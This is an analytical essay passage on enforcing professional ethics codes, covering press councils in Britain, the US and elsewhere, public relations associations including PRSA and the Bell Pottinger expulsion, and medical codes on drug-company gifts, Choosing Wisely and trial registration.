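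Other evidence from Dutch banking gives little reason to attribute the oath's effect to conviction. Weitzel and Kirchler describe an earlier study, using a similar car-loan problem, in which an ethics training programme at a Dutch bank had no effect on the advice staff gave. DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reported research, based on interviews with 800 bankers, in which two thirds of the finance staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it. The minister responded that people who broke it faced disciplinary proceedings and could look for another job. An adviser who does not feel bound by the oath may still be careful with a customer who seems ready to report him.

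## Press councils: published rulings and the freedom to leave

The advisers in the Dutch experiment may have held back because a customer seemed ready to complain. A press council lets any newspaper reader complain, judges the complaint against a written code and publishes its ruling. Most councils can't fine anyone and most publishers are free to leave, so councils show how much published rulings can do with little else to enforce the code.

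### The editors and Frederick Bonfils

American newspaper editors tried to enforce a code before they had a press council. Ken J. Ward describes this attempt in a chapter of Mellinger and Ferré's *Journalism's Ethical Progression* (2020). In April 1923, a year after its founding, the American Society of Newspaper Editors unanimously adopted its Canons of Journalism, which condemned any journalist who used his power for a "selfish or otherwise unworthy purpose". H. J. Wright, who had drafted the canons, immediately asked for a standing committee to apply them. Most of the editors preferred to wait, partly because they feared discouraging colleagues from joining.

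Frederick Bonfils, a member who co-owned the Denver Post, soon gave them a case. In 1922 he signed a contract with a friend, Leo Stack, who claimed a stake in the Teapot Dome oil reserve in Wyoming. The oil magnate Harry Sinclair had obtained the leases in what became a national corruption scandal. Bonfils agreed to pay Stack's costs in return for a share of any settlement. That summer the Post attacked the leases. In September Sinclair agreed to pay $1 million, and the attacks stopped. Bonfils later told a Senate committee that the payment was a valid settlement of Stack's claim and that nobody had discussed the Post's coverage at the meeting. He received $43,000 and was assured of another $174,000.

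The society's board did not vote to censure and suspend Bonfils until February 1926. He then threatened to sue every board member for defamation. The board decided it had no authority to discipline anyone and withdrew the punishment, and Bonfils quietly resigned. Members kept arguing until 1932, when they gave the board power to suspend or expel offenders, but not in past cases.

Suspension would have done Bonfils little harm, since he needed nobody's approval to publish the Post, but each of the people judging him faced a lawsuit. The formula C ≤ N + p × S leaves out the burden on those who impose the punishment. When they are volunteers risking their own money, p can fall to zero even if everybody knows about the breach.

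Fear of Bonfils was only one reason for the retreat. In 1929 the editors were fighting a Minnesota law that let courts silence newspapers, and some compared the society's proposed powers to that censorship. Journalists still raise this objection whenever someone proposes giving a press council more power.

### How a press council works

A press council judges complaints separately from the editors' association, although editors usually keep some seats on it. Editors or publishers write the code. Readers who think an article breaks it can complain, normally free of charge and without a lawyer. The council's staff reject complaints that fall outside the code and send the rest to the newspaper. They try to arrange a settlement, such as a correction, an apology or the removal of a photograph. If that fails, a committee of editors and members of the public decides whether the newspaper broke the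 code. The council publishes the decision and usually expects the newspaper to print it. Newspapers fund the council, often through a levy.

The sanction is therefore mostly embarrassment, plus some lost space and the time an editor spends answering letters. It falls on the newspaper, whose publisher decides whether to stay in the council. A reporter whose contract includes the code cannot leave in the same way.

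Important newspapers never joined the National News Council, which operated in the United States from 1973 to 1984 and had no power to make a newspaper print its findings. According to Time's *Watchdog Without a Bite*, the New York Times said it would not give the council information or explanations because doing so would "encourage an atmosphere of regulation". ABC also refused to cooperate. Richard Salant, then president of CBS News, supported the council, but many of his colleagues did not.

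The American Journalism Review reports that the council upheld 82 of the 242 complaints it evaluated, about a third, so it was not especially lenient. But a ruling does almost no harm to an offender that can ignore it and whose readers may never see it. The council also ran short of money, and Gene Roberts, a former managing editor of the New York Times, thought its small budgets led it to make about as many mistakes as it corrected.

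The standards it applied were not very demanding either. In the terms Downs and colleagues use for treaties, they had little depth. Ugland (2008), in *The Legitimacy and Moral Authority of the National News Council (USA)*, found that the council judged cases by conventional press ethics and broke its own by-laws by letting its media members dominate. He concluded that it probably did more to entrench journalists' existing beliefs than to test them.

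### The phone-hacking inquiries

British newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991, after a government-appointed committee had recommended regulation by statute if they failed to police themselves. Serving editors wrote its Editors' Code of Practice, and an industry body, the Press Standards Board of Finance, collected the levy that funded the PCC. Seven editors and ten members of the public sat on the commission.

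In January 2007 Clive Goodman, royal editor of the News of the World, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator the paper employed, went to prison for intercepting the royal household's voicemail messages. The PCC asked the paper's new editor, Colin Myler, how this could have happened. Myler replied that Goodman was the only member of staff involved. The PCC accepted this and made six recommendations to the industry.

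In July 2009 the Guardian reported that the News of the World's owner had paid more than £1 million to settle cases that threatened to reveal wider hacking. One of the Guardian's sources said that Mulcaire and others had hacked two or three thousand phones. Guardian reporter Nick Davies gave a parliamentary committee an email in which a junior News of the World reporter had transcribed somebody's voicemail, marked "for Neville", the first name of the paper's chief reporter, Neville Thurlbeck.

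According to the Press Complaints Commission's *PCC report on phone message tapping allegations* (2009), the Guardian's editor suggested that the PCC ask the News of the World's owner for the documents held by the police and take evidence from Andy Coulson, who had edited the paper when the hacking took place. The PCC instead wrote to Myler and relied on what Coulson had told Parliament. Myler answered that internal searches had found nothing beyond the one email. The PCC concluded that it had seen no new evidence that anybody else was involved, and that the Guardian's stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing".

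The police had also told Parliament that they had no evidence against other journalists, so the PCC was not alone in its mistake, but its method made the mistake likely. As the Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness* explains, the PCC couldn't demand documents or sworn evidence, and nobody who misled it faced a penalty. It had to weigh the Guardian's anonymous sources against denials from a company that held most of the evidence. A body in that position can judge whether a published article is accurate or intrusive by reading it, but it is much less able to investigate how a newspaper obtained a story.

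In July 2011 the Guardian reported that the News of the World had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. On 6 July the PCC withdrew its 2009 report on phone hacking, and the News of the World closed within days. Baroness Buscombe, who had chaired the PCC, later told the Leveson Inquiry that she regretted the report and was "never comfortable" putting her name to it (Cooper, 2012, *Buscombe "regrets" PCC phone hacking report*).

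The withdrawn report also credited the PCC with raising standards. It cited the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law and had seen a marked fall in complaints about journalists obtaining personal information illegally. But the office's official mentioned the threat of imprisonment and the conviction of private investigators before the PCC's work. Complaints are also a poor measure of a secret practice, because most victims don't know about it.

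The editors' code left out at least one relevant rule, a ban on payments to the police, which a parliamentary committee recommended in 2003. Sir Christopher Meyer, who chaired the PCC at the time, told the Leveson Inquiry that such payments were already a crime. The inquiry pointed out that the code already covered other conduct that could be criminal, including some financial journalism. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the drafters avoided a rule that some newspapers would have found inconvenient.

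### Leaving the Press Complaints Commission

The PCC's most serious loss of a member came a few months before the News of the World closed. Northern & Shell, which published the Daily Express, the Daily Star and OK! magazine, stopped paying the levy, and the funding body excluded its titles on 11 January 2011. The PCC then told readers with new complaints about those titles that it would give them the publisher's contact details.

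Northern & Shell had already withheld the levy once, failing to pay nearly £200,000 for the 13 and a half months to February 2009, according to the funding body, PressBoF (2011). At that rate, leaving saved it about £175,000 a year. Any loss had to come from damage to its reputation with readers, advertisers or politicians, and its managers evidently decided they could bear that.

Richard Desmond, who owned the group, told the Leveson Inquiry that he had lost confidence in the PCC's independence. But witnesses for the company also mentioned Meyer's public rebuke of Peter Hill, the Express's editor, over the paper's coverage of Madeleine McCann, a three-year-old British girl who disappeared in Portugal in 2007. The rebuke was meant to discipline the group, but it may have contributed to its decision to leave.

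A council that fears losing members may avoid criticising the larger ones. Baroness Buscombe said that three editors had threatened to leave after rulings against them, although the editors disputed her account and none carried out the threat. Lord Justice Leveson, who led the inquiry, found it hard to believe that fear of losing a big publisher had no influence on the PCC. His inference from the PCC's incentives is plausible, but showing that the PCC treated large publishers more gently would require comparing its decisions on similar complaints against large and small publishers.

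Northern & Shell's departure also offers some evidence on whether membership had affected the Express. The Leveson Inquiry noted that the titles still followed the editors' code after leaving. Full Fact's *Express corrects claim on Incapacity Benefit* (2011) reports that within weeks the Express corrected a false claim about benefit statistics, although no outside adjudicator could have made it do so. Following the code may have become a habit in the newsroom, or the paper might always have corrected an error that a fact-checking organisation had exposed. Neither explanation suggests that the threat of a PCC ruling had much effect, but a single correction is weak evidence of the paper's general conduct.

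### The failed attempt to make leaving expensive

In November 2012, Leveson recommended that the press keep writing its own rules, with a new regulator independent of editors and an outside body to check that the regulator met certain standards. He also wanted publishers to have a financial incentive to join. The government created the outside body, the Press Recognition Panel, by royal charter, and Parliament provided the incentive in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013.

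Suppose a footballer spends £400,000 on lawyers suing a newspaper for libel over a true story, and loses. Normally the footballer pays that bill and most of the newspaper's. Under section 40, a newspaper that had refused to join a recognised regulator would normally have paid both bills even though it had won, because membership would have given the footballer access to cheap arbitration.

No government ever brought section 40 into force, and Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024. Most large publishers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in September 2014 and has never applied for recognition. Northern & Shell came back as a member. The Financial Times and the Guardian stayed out and handle their own complaints. Impress, a rival regulator, won recognition in 2016, but its members are mostly small local and online publishers.

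The newspapers had a serious objection, because a law that makes publishers pay legal costs even when they win would discourage accurate reporting about rich people who are quick to sue. But repealing the law removed the main incentive to join the recognised system. Street and colleagues, writing after the 2024 general election, ask whether the inquiry let governments put off a difficult problem or whether the press had enough political power to block reform. The main parties' manifestos that year did not mention press regulation, which would fit either explanation.

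### What IPSO's record shows

IPSO has more powers than the PCC had. Publishers sign contracts with it, and it can decide where a newspaper must print a correction. It can also investigate a publisher's overall standards and impose fines of up to £1 million. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) found that IPSO had never opened a standards investigation or issued a fine, and could not require a publisher to apologise. The table shows the panel's figures for complaints.

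| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints rejected or assessed | 7,876 | 6,524 | 6,284 |
| Complaints investigated | 364 | 307 | 364 |
| Complaints upheld at a hearing | 52 | 43 | 53 |
| Upheld, as a share of all complaints | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Upheld, as a share of those investigated | 14% | 14% | 15% |

Critics usually quote the share of all complaints that are upheld. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), written for campaigners who want tougher regulation, adds that IPSO dismissed 3,785 complaints at the first stage in 2025 without publishing its reasons. But a low share doesn't by itself show leniency, because many people may complain about the same article, and others object to an opinion or to something the code doesn't cover. To show how many of the rejected complaints were sound, someone independent would have to read a sample of them.

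IPSO prefers to cite the 68% of its 2025 investigations that it says ended favourably for the complainant. Applied to the 364 investigations in the table, that would be about 248 cases, made up of 53 upheld rulings and about 195 settlements. IPSO's own total of 555 investigations included 191 complaints it classed as "not lead", which it had not counted before. According to the Press Recognition Panel, upheld complaints and settlements together made up less than 4% of all complaints. The panel has an interest too, since it exists to recognise regulators and IPSO won't apply.

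Neither set of figures measures conduct. Journalism.co.uk's article on the 2025 results, *IPSO Annual Report*, describes press standards as "on the rise" in its headline, yet IPSO upheld ten more complaints than in 2024. The increase doesn't prove that standards fell either, because the number of upheld complaints depends on who complains and how IPSO sifts the complaints.

The unused powers are stronger evidence. A newspaper deciding whether to run an intrusive story can ignore a £1 million fine that IPSO has never imposed in more than a decade. IPSO has had a possible case for using its powers, though it could argue that no publisher has behaved badly enough. In 2024 the Jewish Chronicle published a series of articles by a freelance journalist about the war in Gaza, and doubts about them became public. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* reports that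 IPSO was satisfied with the newspaper's response because it had quickly removed the articles and apologised. IPSO worked with the newspaper on its standards for the first half of 2025 instead of opening a formal investigation. That may have been what helped the newspaper most, but it gave other publishers little reason to fear an investigation.

IPSO has also begun to deal with generative AI. In early 2026 it published an article by its standards policy officer on its approach to AI-generated content, which raises questions of sourcing, accuracy and transparency, and held a webinar on the subject for journalists. It also announced a consultation on the Editors' Code. A newspaper that prints a quotation invented by an AI tool can already be in breach of the code's accuracy clause, so a complaint would not need a new rule. Readers are less able to complain about the undisclosed use of AI in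 an accurate article, because they would first have to find out about it.

### Councils with a law behind them

Danish newspapers can't opt out of their press council, because the Media Liability Act of 1991 covers them whether or not they volunteer. The council can order an editor to publish a ruling, and an editor who refuses commits an offence. But it can't fine a newspaper for the original breach, so the penalty for that breach is still the embarrassment of publishing the ruling.

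Ireland offered a reward instead. Its Defamation Act of 2009 created a defence for fair and reasonable publication on matters of public interest. In judging that defence, courts could consider how far a Press Council member had followed the council's code and decisions. A publisher outside the council could still use the defence by showing that it followed equivalent standards. The incentive was much gentler than section 40, because a publisher that stayed out didn't have to pay for a case it had won.

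Nearly all the main newspapers in Sweden and Finland take part in their country's press council voluntarily. The Swedish council, which dates from 1916, makes an offending newspaper publish the decision and pay a modest fee. The Finnish council imposes no fines, but its members promise to publish its rulings promptly. *The Trust Factor* (Chernow, 2015) reports that the Ethical Journalism Network singled out Norway's similar voluntary system in its survey of 16 countries. Where every serious competitor belongs to the council, leaving it could make a newspaper look disreputable.

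Seven West Media, which owned the West Australian, took that risk in 2012, when it left the Australian Press Council and set up its own complaints body. The council had been asking members for more money and firmer commitments. After Seven West left, the council required members to give four years' notice before leaving. A newspaper angry about one ruling would still have to pay and answer complaints for four more years, and its anger might pass in that time. The rule is cheaper and less threatening to press freedom than any measure that needs a law, but publishers still have to agree to it.

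The experience of these countries does not show that legal backing or high membership produces better journalism. Publishers that already behave well may be more willing to accept a strong council, the same selection problem that von Stein found with treaties. None of these reforms came with a count of breaches before and after, for publishers inside and outside the council.

### What journalists say influences them

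The MediaAcT project surveyed 1,762 journalists in 14 countries, including Tunisia and Jordan, because there was hardly any evidence on whether journalists think press councils affect them (*Final Report Summary*). *How effective is media self-regulation?* (Fengler, Eberwein and colleagues, 2015) reports that the journalists generally credited councils with moderate influence at best, and rated the law and their own newsroom's rules as more influential.

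The formula would predict that ranking, since courts can award damages and employers can dismiss people, while a council usually does neither. But a reporter who obeys the company handbook may be obeying the council's code without realizing it. The PCC's 2009 inquiry found that British newspapers widely required their journalists to comply with the Editors' Code and trained them in it. The survey also records people's impressions rather than what they did, a weakness Kaptein and Schwartz identified in research on company codes.

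### Quick corrections without the state

Defenders of press councils value them for reasons other than punishment. Ariev (2015), in *Media responsibility and ethics in a changing media environment*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, argues that self-regulation reduces the state's influence over the media and helps people settle disputes out of court. People whom a newspaper has misquoted usually want a quick correction rather than damages two years later. A council that publishers run themselves also avoids the danger that a government with the power to punish inaccurate newspapers will use it against hostile ones.

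The evidence for this service is better than the evidence that councils deter misconduct. The Leveson Inquiry strongly criticized the PCC as a regulator but found that most complainants were satisfied with the settlements it arranged. The PCC's staff also ran a 24-hour helpline and could warn editors before they published. Baroness Buscombe said the staff could sometimes stop a picture or story within minutes if it might break the code.

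The code's effect is unusually easy to see in these cases, because the conduct was already happening and changed soon after someone invoked the rule. Gerry McCann, Madeleine's father, testified that photographers had been constantly taking pictures that included his two younger children, and that this "quickly stopped" after he contacted the PCC. There was no rival explanation, such as a change in the law or in public opinion.

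The PCC had less success when it tried to change how newspapers wrote about a whole subject. Leveson thought that reporting on some aspects of mental health had improved after the PCC issued guidance and trained journalists, though he found this hard to judge and charities said that problems remained. The PCC also endorsed a style guide on transgender people, which went to editors in 2011. Helen Belcher of Trans Media Watch, which wrote the guide, told the inquiry that the guide's effect had been extremely limited.

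A newspaper loses far more by giving up a story that sells papers for months than by calling off a photographer, which loses it one picture. The McCanns had to go to court over such a story. They sued the Express and Star newspapers over articles suggesting that the couple had caused their daughter's death, and in March 2008 the publisher paid £550,000 in damages and apologised on its front pages.

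## Public relations codes: expulsion without a licence to lose

Public relations consultants advise companies, governments and charities on how to present themselves, and in Britain and the United States they need no licence to do it. The strongest penalty a professional association can impose is therefore expulsion, and how much that harms a consultant depends on how clients react.

Suppose an agency earns 5 million a year in fees, and clients who account for 2% of that insist on hiring association members. If the association expels the agency quietly, the agency loses 100,000 a year. Now suppose the association also publishes its reasons, and clients worth another 20% of fees leave in response. The loss rises to 1.1 million a year. If newspapers had already reported the misconduct, most of those clients would have left anyway, and the expulsion would add little beyond the first 100,000.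 Expulsion hurts most when the association tells clients something they didn't know, which requires it to investigate well and publish what it finds.

### Fifty years of enforcement in America

The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) adopted its first code in 1950, two years after it was founded. According to *PRSA & Ethics* (Whitman and Guthrie, 2018), a handbook by two senior members for the society's ethics board, the society set up a nine-member Grievance Board in 1962 to investigate complaints. Panels of six judges heard cases in each district, and the directors had the final say. The bylaws prohibited any publicity about the Grievance Board's actions, so clients would not have learned of an investigation from the society.

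Over 50 years PRSA considered 232 cases, investigated more than 65% of them and formally sanctioned 11 members. Six of the 11 sanctions came before 1973 and followed a court finding. The other five came from PRSA's own investigations between 1974 and 2000.

PRSA had about 9,000 members in 1981 and about 20,000 in 2000. Suppose membership averaged 13,000 over those 26 years and 5% of members broke the code each year. That makes 650 offenders a year. With one sanction roughly every five years, an offender's annual chance of punishment was about 1 in 3,400. If expulsion would have cost $10,000 in lost business, the expected penalty was $3, or $15 if only 1% of members broke the code. Nobody knows the true rate, but at any plausible rate the expected penalty was too small to deter a consultant who wanted to keep a valuable client.

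Whitman and Guthrie say that most of the allegations were groundless and that most early complaints concerned business practices rather than ethics. Bob Frause, who led the rewriting of the code, gave a different explanation. He told the Seattle newspaper The Stranger in 2000 that accused members denied everything, blamed their subordinates and threatened the ethics board with expensive lawsuits. "We simply could not get to the truth," he said. The trade publication O'Dwyer's, a persistent critic of PRSA, later reported on a memo in which Frause also said that members refused to supply evidence and that it was hard to tie wrongdoing to a particular member. If Frause was right, the board could not have known how many allegations were groundless.

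The volunteers on the ethics board were in much the same position as the newspaper editors who backed down when Frederick Bonfils threatened to sue them. A district panel could not force anyone to hand over documents, and its members had their own firms to run.

In August 1986 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued PRSA's president, Anthony Franco, who headed a Detroit public relations firm. It alleged that in June 1985 he had bought shares in Crowley, Milner and Company while holding important non-public information (SEC, 1986). Franco consented to an injunction without admitting or denying the allegations, and he resigned as president.

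Since 1963 the society had told members who did financial work to obey the Commission's rules, so its code already covered such conduct. But a regulator with legal powers brought the case. Franco gave up a prominent office, and ordinary members hold no such office. Any member who feared expulsion could also resign first.

### Why PRSA gave up punishment

In 1999 PRSA hired the Ethics Resource Center, a Washington non-profit, to help it revise the code. The research the center collected included telephone interviews and focus groups from that April, in which participants thought enforcement was ineffective but should stay because it improved the image of public relations. This is a clear example of what sociologists call decoupling. In October the society's assembly split evenly on whether the code should have strong enforcement or rely on voluntary compliance.

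The Center then surveyed all 20,266 members, and 2,099 replied. In its February 2000 report, 76% of respondents supported revoking the membership of people who failed to meet the code's standards, and 85% supported ethics education. These figures may overstate support for both, because members who cared about ethics were probably more likely to reply.

The ethics board chose to rely on education alone. Whitman and Guthrie recall three years of argument over whether PRSA wanted to be known "for the number of people it kicks out each year" or for inspiring good practice, although the old system had expelled hardly anyone. The new code, which the assembly adopted in October 2000, ended investigations and trials. The directors kept the right to expel someone whom a government agency had sanctioned or a court had convicted for conduct that broke the code. This preserved the route that had led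 to most of the sanctions, but the code has no penalty for anything the law doesn't already punish.

Members may not realise how little enforcement remains, because the pledge reproduced in PRSA Georgia's *Code of Ethics* has them accept consequences for misconduct "up to and including membership revocation".

In return for giving up enforcement, Frause got the ethics board, which had been barred from talking to the press, the right to publicly criticise a member or a company and cite the clause it thought they had broken. In principle, public criticism was a stronger sanction than a secret trial, since expulsion does harm mostly through what clients learn. But volunteers still had to accuse a colleague in public and face the same lawyers, and Frause told The Stranger that the national board had been very nervous about it.

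Later disputes suggest that members missed having somewhere to take a complaint. O'Dwyer's reported that in 2004 all but one member of the ethics board signed a three-page letter of charges against the society's own nominating committee. The board could no longer investigate, so they had to ask the directors to do it. In July 2018 two members who wanted reform, Susan Hart and Mary Beth West, accused two former national chairs of breaking the code on an online discussion board for members, according to Bulldog Reporter's *PRSA tension escalates as Wells Fargo comms execs face new attacks* (2018). *Austin, We Have a Nomenclature Problem* (2018), an article by one of the two, objected that the title "Board of Ethics" implies a body that judges cases. A public accusation that nobody adjudicates is also unfair to the accused, who have no way to clear their names.

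### Does education do better?

PRSA's argument for education is stronger than it may sound, because the alternative was a penalty with an expected cost of a few dollars, which would deter almost nobody. Teaching only had to change a few decisions to do better. Whitman and Guthrie also say that members generally had little understanding of what unethical conduct was. A consultant who doesn't know that she should disclose who is paying for a "grassroots" campaign may well do so once someone tells her.

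The new code should help with this because it gives examples of improper conduct, such as a member who represents a ski manufacturer and gives expensive racing skis to a magazine columnist in the hope of favourable articles. The honesty-oath experiments support this approach, since the wordings that named a specific act worked best.

But many of the people Frause tried to investigate must have known what they had done, because they sent for their lawyers. The membership survey suggests that ignorance was only part of the problem. Half of the respondents reported pressure to compromise their ethical standards, against a national average of 13%, and seven of the 11 most common kinds of misconduct they had observed related to management. Training doesn't stop a boss from ordering a front group or make it less risky for a practitioner to refuse.

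The amount of ethics education also matters, and PRSA requires little of most members. According to its *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, accredited members, who have passed the society's professional examination, must earn at least one continuing education unit in ethics every three years. Only about a fifth of members were accredited around 2010.

About 30% of the PRSA members surveyed in 2000 had observed misconduct, which matched the national average. PRSA could have repeated the question every few years after the new code came in. A fall relative to other occupations would have been modest evidence for education, although training also teaches people to notice misconduct and could push the figure up. The existing surveys show that practitioners like the idea of ethics education, but they provide little evidence of its effect on their work. Ethics training at a Dutch bank did not change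 the advice staff gave, which is a reason for pessimism, though selling loans is a different job from public relations.

Other associations moved in the same direction. Writing about New Zealand in *Ethics – Who needs them?*, Marshall (2002) asks why consultants should accept a code when membership is voluntary, and reports that the newly revised codes put education ahead of discipline. Canada's society kept its disciplinary powers, and a National Judicial and Ethics Committee can enforce the Canadian code, with expulsion as the heaviest sanction (*The Recent Narrative*).

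### Bell Pottinger

The British trade body for public relations firms, the PRCA, expelled a member firm in September 2017. Expulsion was its heaviest penalty, and the firm was bankrupt within days. People often cite the case as proof that expulsion can work. The PRCA's members were mainly companies, so its charter was closer to an industry association's code than to one that binds individual consultants.

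Bell Pottinger was among the best-known public relations firms in London. Its co-founder Tim Bell had worked on Margaret Thatcher's election campaigns, and the firm had long accepted clients that others avoided, including the government of Belarus. Early in 2016 it began working for Oakbay Investments, a South African company owned by the Gupta family, for a reported £100,000 a month. Critics accused the Guptas of using their friendship with President Jacob Zuma to win state contracts and influence the choice of ministers.

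The campaign directed public anger towards white-owned business, with messages about "economic apartheid". South African journalists and opposition politicians accused the firm of stirring up racial hostility to protect its client, and of using fake social media accounts to spread the messages. Bell Pottinger gave up the account in April 2017. That summer South African news organisations published a large cache of leaked emails from the Guptas' businesses, including details of the campaign. In July the firm's chief executive, James Henderson, apologised, dismissed the partner in charge of the account and suspended other staff. Bell Pottinger also hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to review what had happened.

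The Democratic Alliance, South Africa's main opposition party, complained to the PRCA in July. The association could judge the case without a rule about racial division. *The Code of Athens* (Watson, 2013) quotes the opening of the association's charter, which gave members a "positive duty to observe the highest standards" in their work. Vague wording usually helps the accused, but here it let the association condemn a campaign that the charter's drafters had probably never imagined.

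Henderson resigned on 3 September. The next day the PRCA expelled Bell Pottinger for at least five years, and the firm published the lawyers' findings that some of the campaign material was potentially racially divisive and breached ethical principles. Over the following week more clients left, including HSBC, and a large shareholder gave up its stake. The firm failed to find a buyer and went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 12 September.

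The order of events makes it hard to attribute the collapse to the expulsion. Some clients left before the PRCA ruled, including the bank Investec and the luxury goods group Richemont, whose chairman, Johann Rupert, had been a target of the campaign. Those who left afterwards were reacting to the chief executive's resignation, the lawyers' findings and the expulsion, which all came within about a day. Any one of these might have been enough for a bank that was already nervous. The PRCA had also learned of the misconduct from the same journalists and politicians as everyone else, so its ruling contained few new facts.

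The expulsion may still have had an effect of its own. A client that has read hostile articles can believe that the firm is the victim of a political fight abroad. That is harder to believe after the firm's own trade association, whose members might one day want the same leniency, has called the work unethical. The ruling also gave hesitant clients a clear time to leave and a reason they didn't have to explain. The complaint, public from July, may have contributed to some of the earlier departures. Most likely, press exposure had already badly damaged the firm and the expulsion hastened its end, perhaps by weeks or months. Without the press coverage, there would probably have been no complaint.

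The case is poor evidence that the code constrained Bell Pottinger. The firm was a PRCA member throughout the campaign and dropped the client as public criticism grew, before anyone had complained to the PRCA. Any constraint would have to appear later, in other firms that turned down similar work because of the case. Those decisions are private, and a firm that refuses a client like the Guptas may fear leaked emails rather than the PRCA. The people involved could still practise, and the firm's Asian business continued under a new name, Klareco.

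### Guidance on artificial intelligence

PRSA has since applied its educational approach to AI. It credits Michelle Egan, its 2023 chair, with leading the creation of *Promise & Pitfalls*, the ethics board's framework on best practice for using AI under the existing code. The British associations have published their own guidance.

The ethics board that wrote PRSA's guidance cannot decide complaints under it. If a member sent newspapers quotations from an expert she had invented with AI, the board could criticise her publicly, but the directors could expel her only after a court or government agency had acted. In Britain, the PRCA and the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, which represents individual practitioners, both had complaints procedures when Watson described their codes in 2013. A newspaper that had printed the invented quotations could complain about the dishonesty only if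 the consultant belonged to one of them.

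## Medical codes with and without a gatekeeper

Doctors need more approvals to work than public relations consultants do. A state board licenses them, hospitals decide who may treat patients on their premises, specialty boards certify their training, and journals decide whether to publish their research. But much of the profession's ethical guidance isn't tied to any of these approvals, so a doctor can ignore it without losing any of them. Other rules are conditions of an approval the doctor needs. Because medicine has both kinds of rules, comparing them can show how much difference a gatekeeper makes.

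### Gifts from drug companies

Drug companies give doctors meals, travel, free samples and speaking fees, hoping they will prescribe the companies' products. In 1990 the AMA adopted guidelines on these gifts. Doctors could accept gifts of modest value that benefited patients or related to their work, such as a textbook, a pen or a meal. They could not accept cash, gifts with strings attached, or travel expenses for just attending a conference.

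Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed American doctors about their dealings with industry in 2003–04, more than a decade later, and again in 2009.

| In the past year, the doctor had | 2003–04 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Any relationship with industry | 94% | 84% |
| Food or drink at work | 83% | 71% |
| Reimbursed costs of meetings or education | 35% | 18% |

The AMA allowed modest meals and samples, so a doctor who accepted a sandwich from a sales representative was complying with the guidelines. The 94% therefore doesn't prove that doctors ignored them, though critics often quote it as proof. It does show that the guidelines had little depth, in the sense Downs and colleagues use for treaties. The reimbursements are better evidence of a breach. The AMA let companies pay the expenses of speakers but not of ordinary attendees, so some unknown part of the 35% had broken the rule.

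The fall between the two surveys is poor evidence that the guidelines worked, because they were already 13 years old when it began. In the meantime, the drug manufacturers' trade association had tightened its own code, and some states and teaching hospitals had restricted gifts.

Nobody checked whether doctors complied with the AMA's gift guidelines. The AMA kept no record of gifts, and a doctor who accepted a forbidden trip risked at most a complaint to an association he could leave. When the AMA ran a campaign in 2001 to teach doctors the guidelines, drug companies paid for much of it. Since 2013 a federal law has required manufacturers to record most payments to doctors, and the government publishes them. Patients can look up these payments, but the law exempts free samples and doesn't require manufacturers to report whether a payment met the AMA's standard.

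### Lists of unnecessary care

The Choosing Wisely campaign asked doctors to give up common tests and treatments that seldom help patients, a bigger sacrifice than turning down a free lunch. The American Board of Internal Medicine's foundation started the campaign in 2012, and specialty societies drew up the lists of tests and treatments. Each society wrote for its own members, so the lists closely resemble a practitioner-written code.

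In 2015 Alan Rosenberg and colleagues, who worked for or with the insurer Anthem, published a study of seven of the listed services. They used insurance claims for about 25 million people and followed each service for at least ten quarters, starting before the campaign, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Use of only two of the seven fell, and the other five stayed level or rose, according to Jackie Syrop, who covered the study for a managed-care journal. The Hospitalist's *Have the Choosing Wisely campaign recommendations led to changes in practice?* reports that scans for uncomplicated headache fell from 14.9% to 13.4% of patients, and heart imaging in people without heart disease from 10.8% to 9.7%.

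For every 1,000 patients with a simple headache, doctors ordered 134 scans instead of 149. That reduction of a tenth is worthwhile for a campaign that cost so little. But the study had no comparison group of doctors the campaign hadn't reached, so some or all of the fall may have had another cause, such as concern about radiation. The blog Science-Based Medicine also cautioned that three years was too short for a full assessment.

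Ignorance doesn't explain the results well. The Incidental Economist's *I don't want to be right about Choosing Wisely*, written by a doctor, argued that practising doctors already knew all the recommendations, and challenged readers to find one who didn't know that antibiotics were overused for sinusitis. If so, the lists could add little to N, the weight of a doctor's own scruples, while C, the cost of obeying, remained. A doctor who refuses a scan may lose a fee, disappoint the patient and worry about being sued if the headache turns out to be a tumour.

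The societies also chose what to put on the lists. Nancy Morden and colleagues pointed out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that the orthopaedic surgeons' list included an over-the-counter supplement for arthritic knees but no major operation. A sceptic would expect this, since surgeons earn their living from operations.

The insurer, Anthem, checked only what doctors had billed. Claims records can't show whether a particular patient had a good reason for a scan, and no doctor lost anything for ordering one. Anthem could have become a gatekeeper by refusing to pay. The Hospitalist similarly concluded that widespread change would probably need financial incentives, feedback to individual doctors and changes to hospital systems.

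### Registering trials

Researchers need medical journals to publish their work, and in 2005 journal editors used that leverage to require researchers to describe each trial in a public register before enrolling patients. Without registration, a researcher can run five trials of a drug and publish only the one that went well, or measure a dozen outcomes and report only the one that looks best. Registration makes both harder because readers can see what is missing.

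The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, told researchers that its journals would consider only registered trials for publication. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), the editors' own review of the policy, reported that ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest register, held 13,153 trials before the rule and 22,714 a month after it took effect. By April 2007 it held more than 40,000.

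Few codes have left evidence of their effect as clear as the rise in trial registrations, which lasted beyond the editors' deadline. The register opened in 2000 and took in about 50 trials a week on average before the editors acted. Laine and colleagues reported more than 200 a week in 2007, which suggests the surge before the deadline was not just researchers rushing to register trials they were already running. The law is an unlikely explanation for the jump. As HealthDay notes, a 1997 act already required registration of trials in serious or life-threatening conditions, and it had applied throughout the years when registrations were low. A new federal law extended the requirement later in 2007, so growth after that can't be credited to the editors alone.

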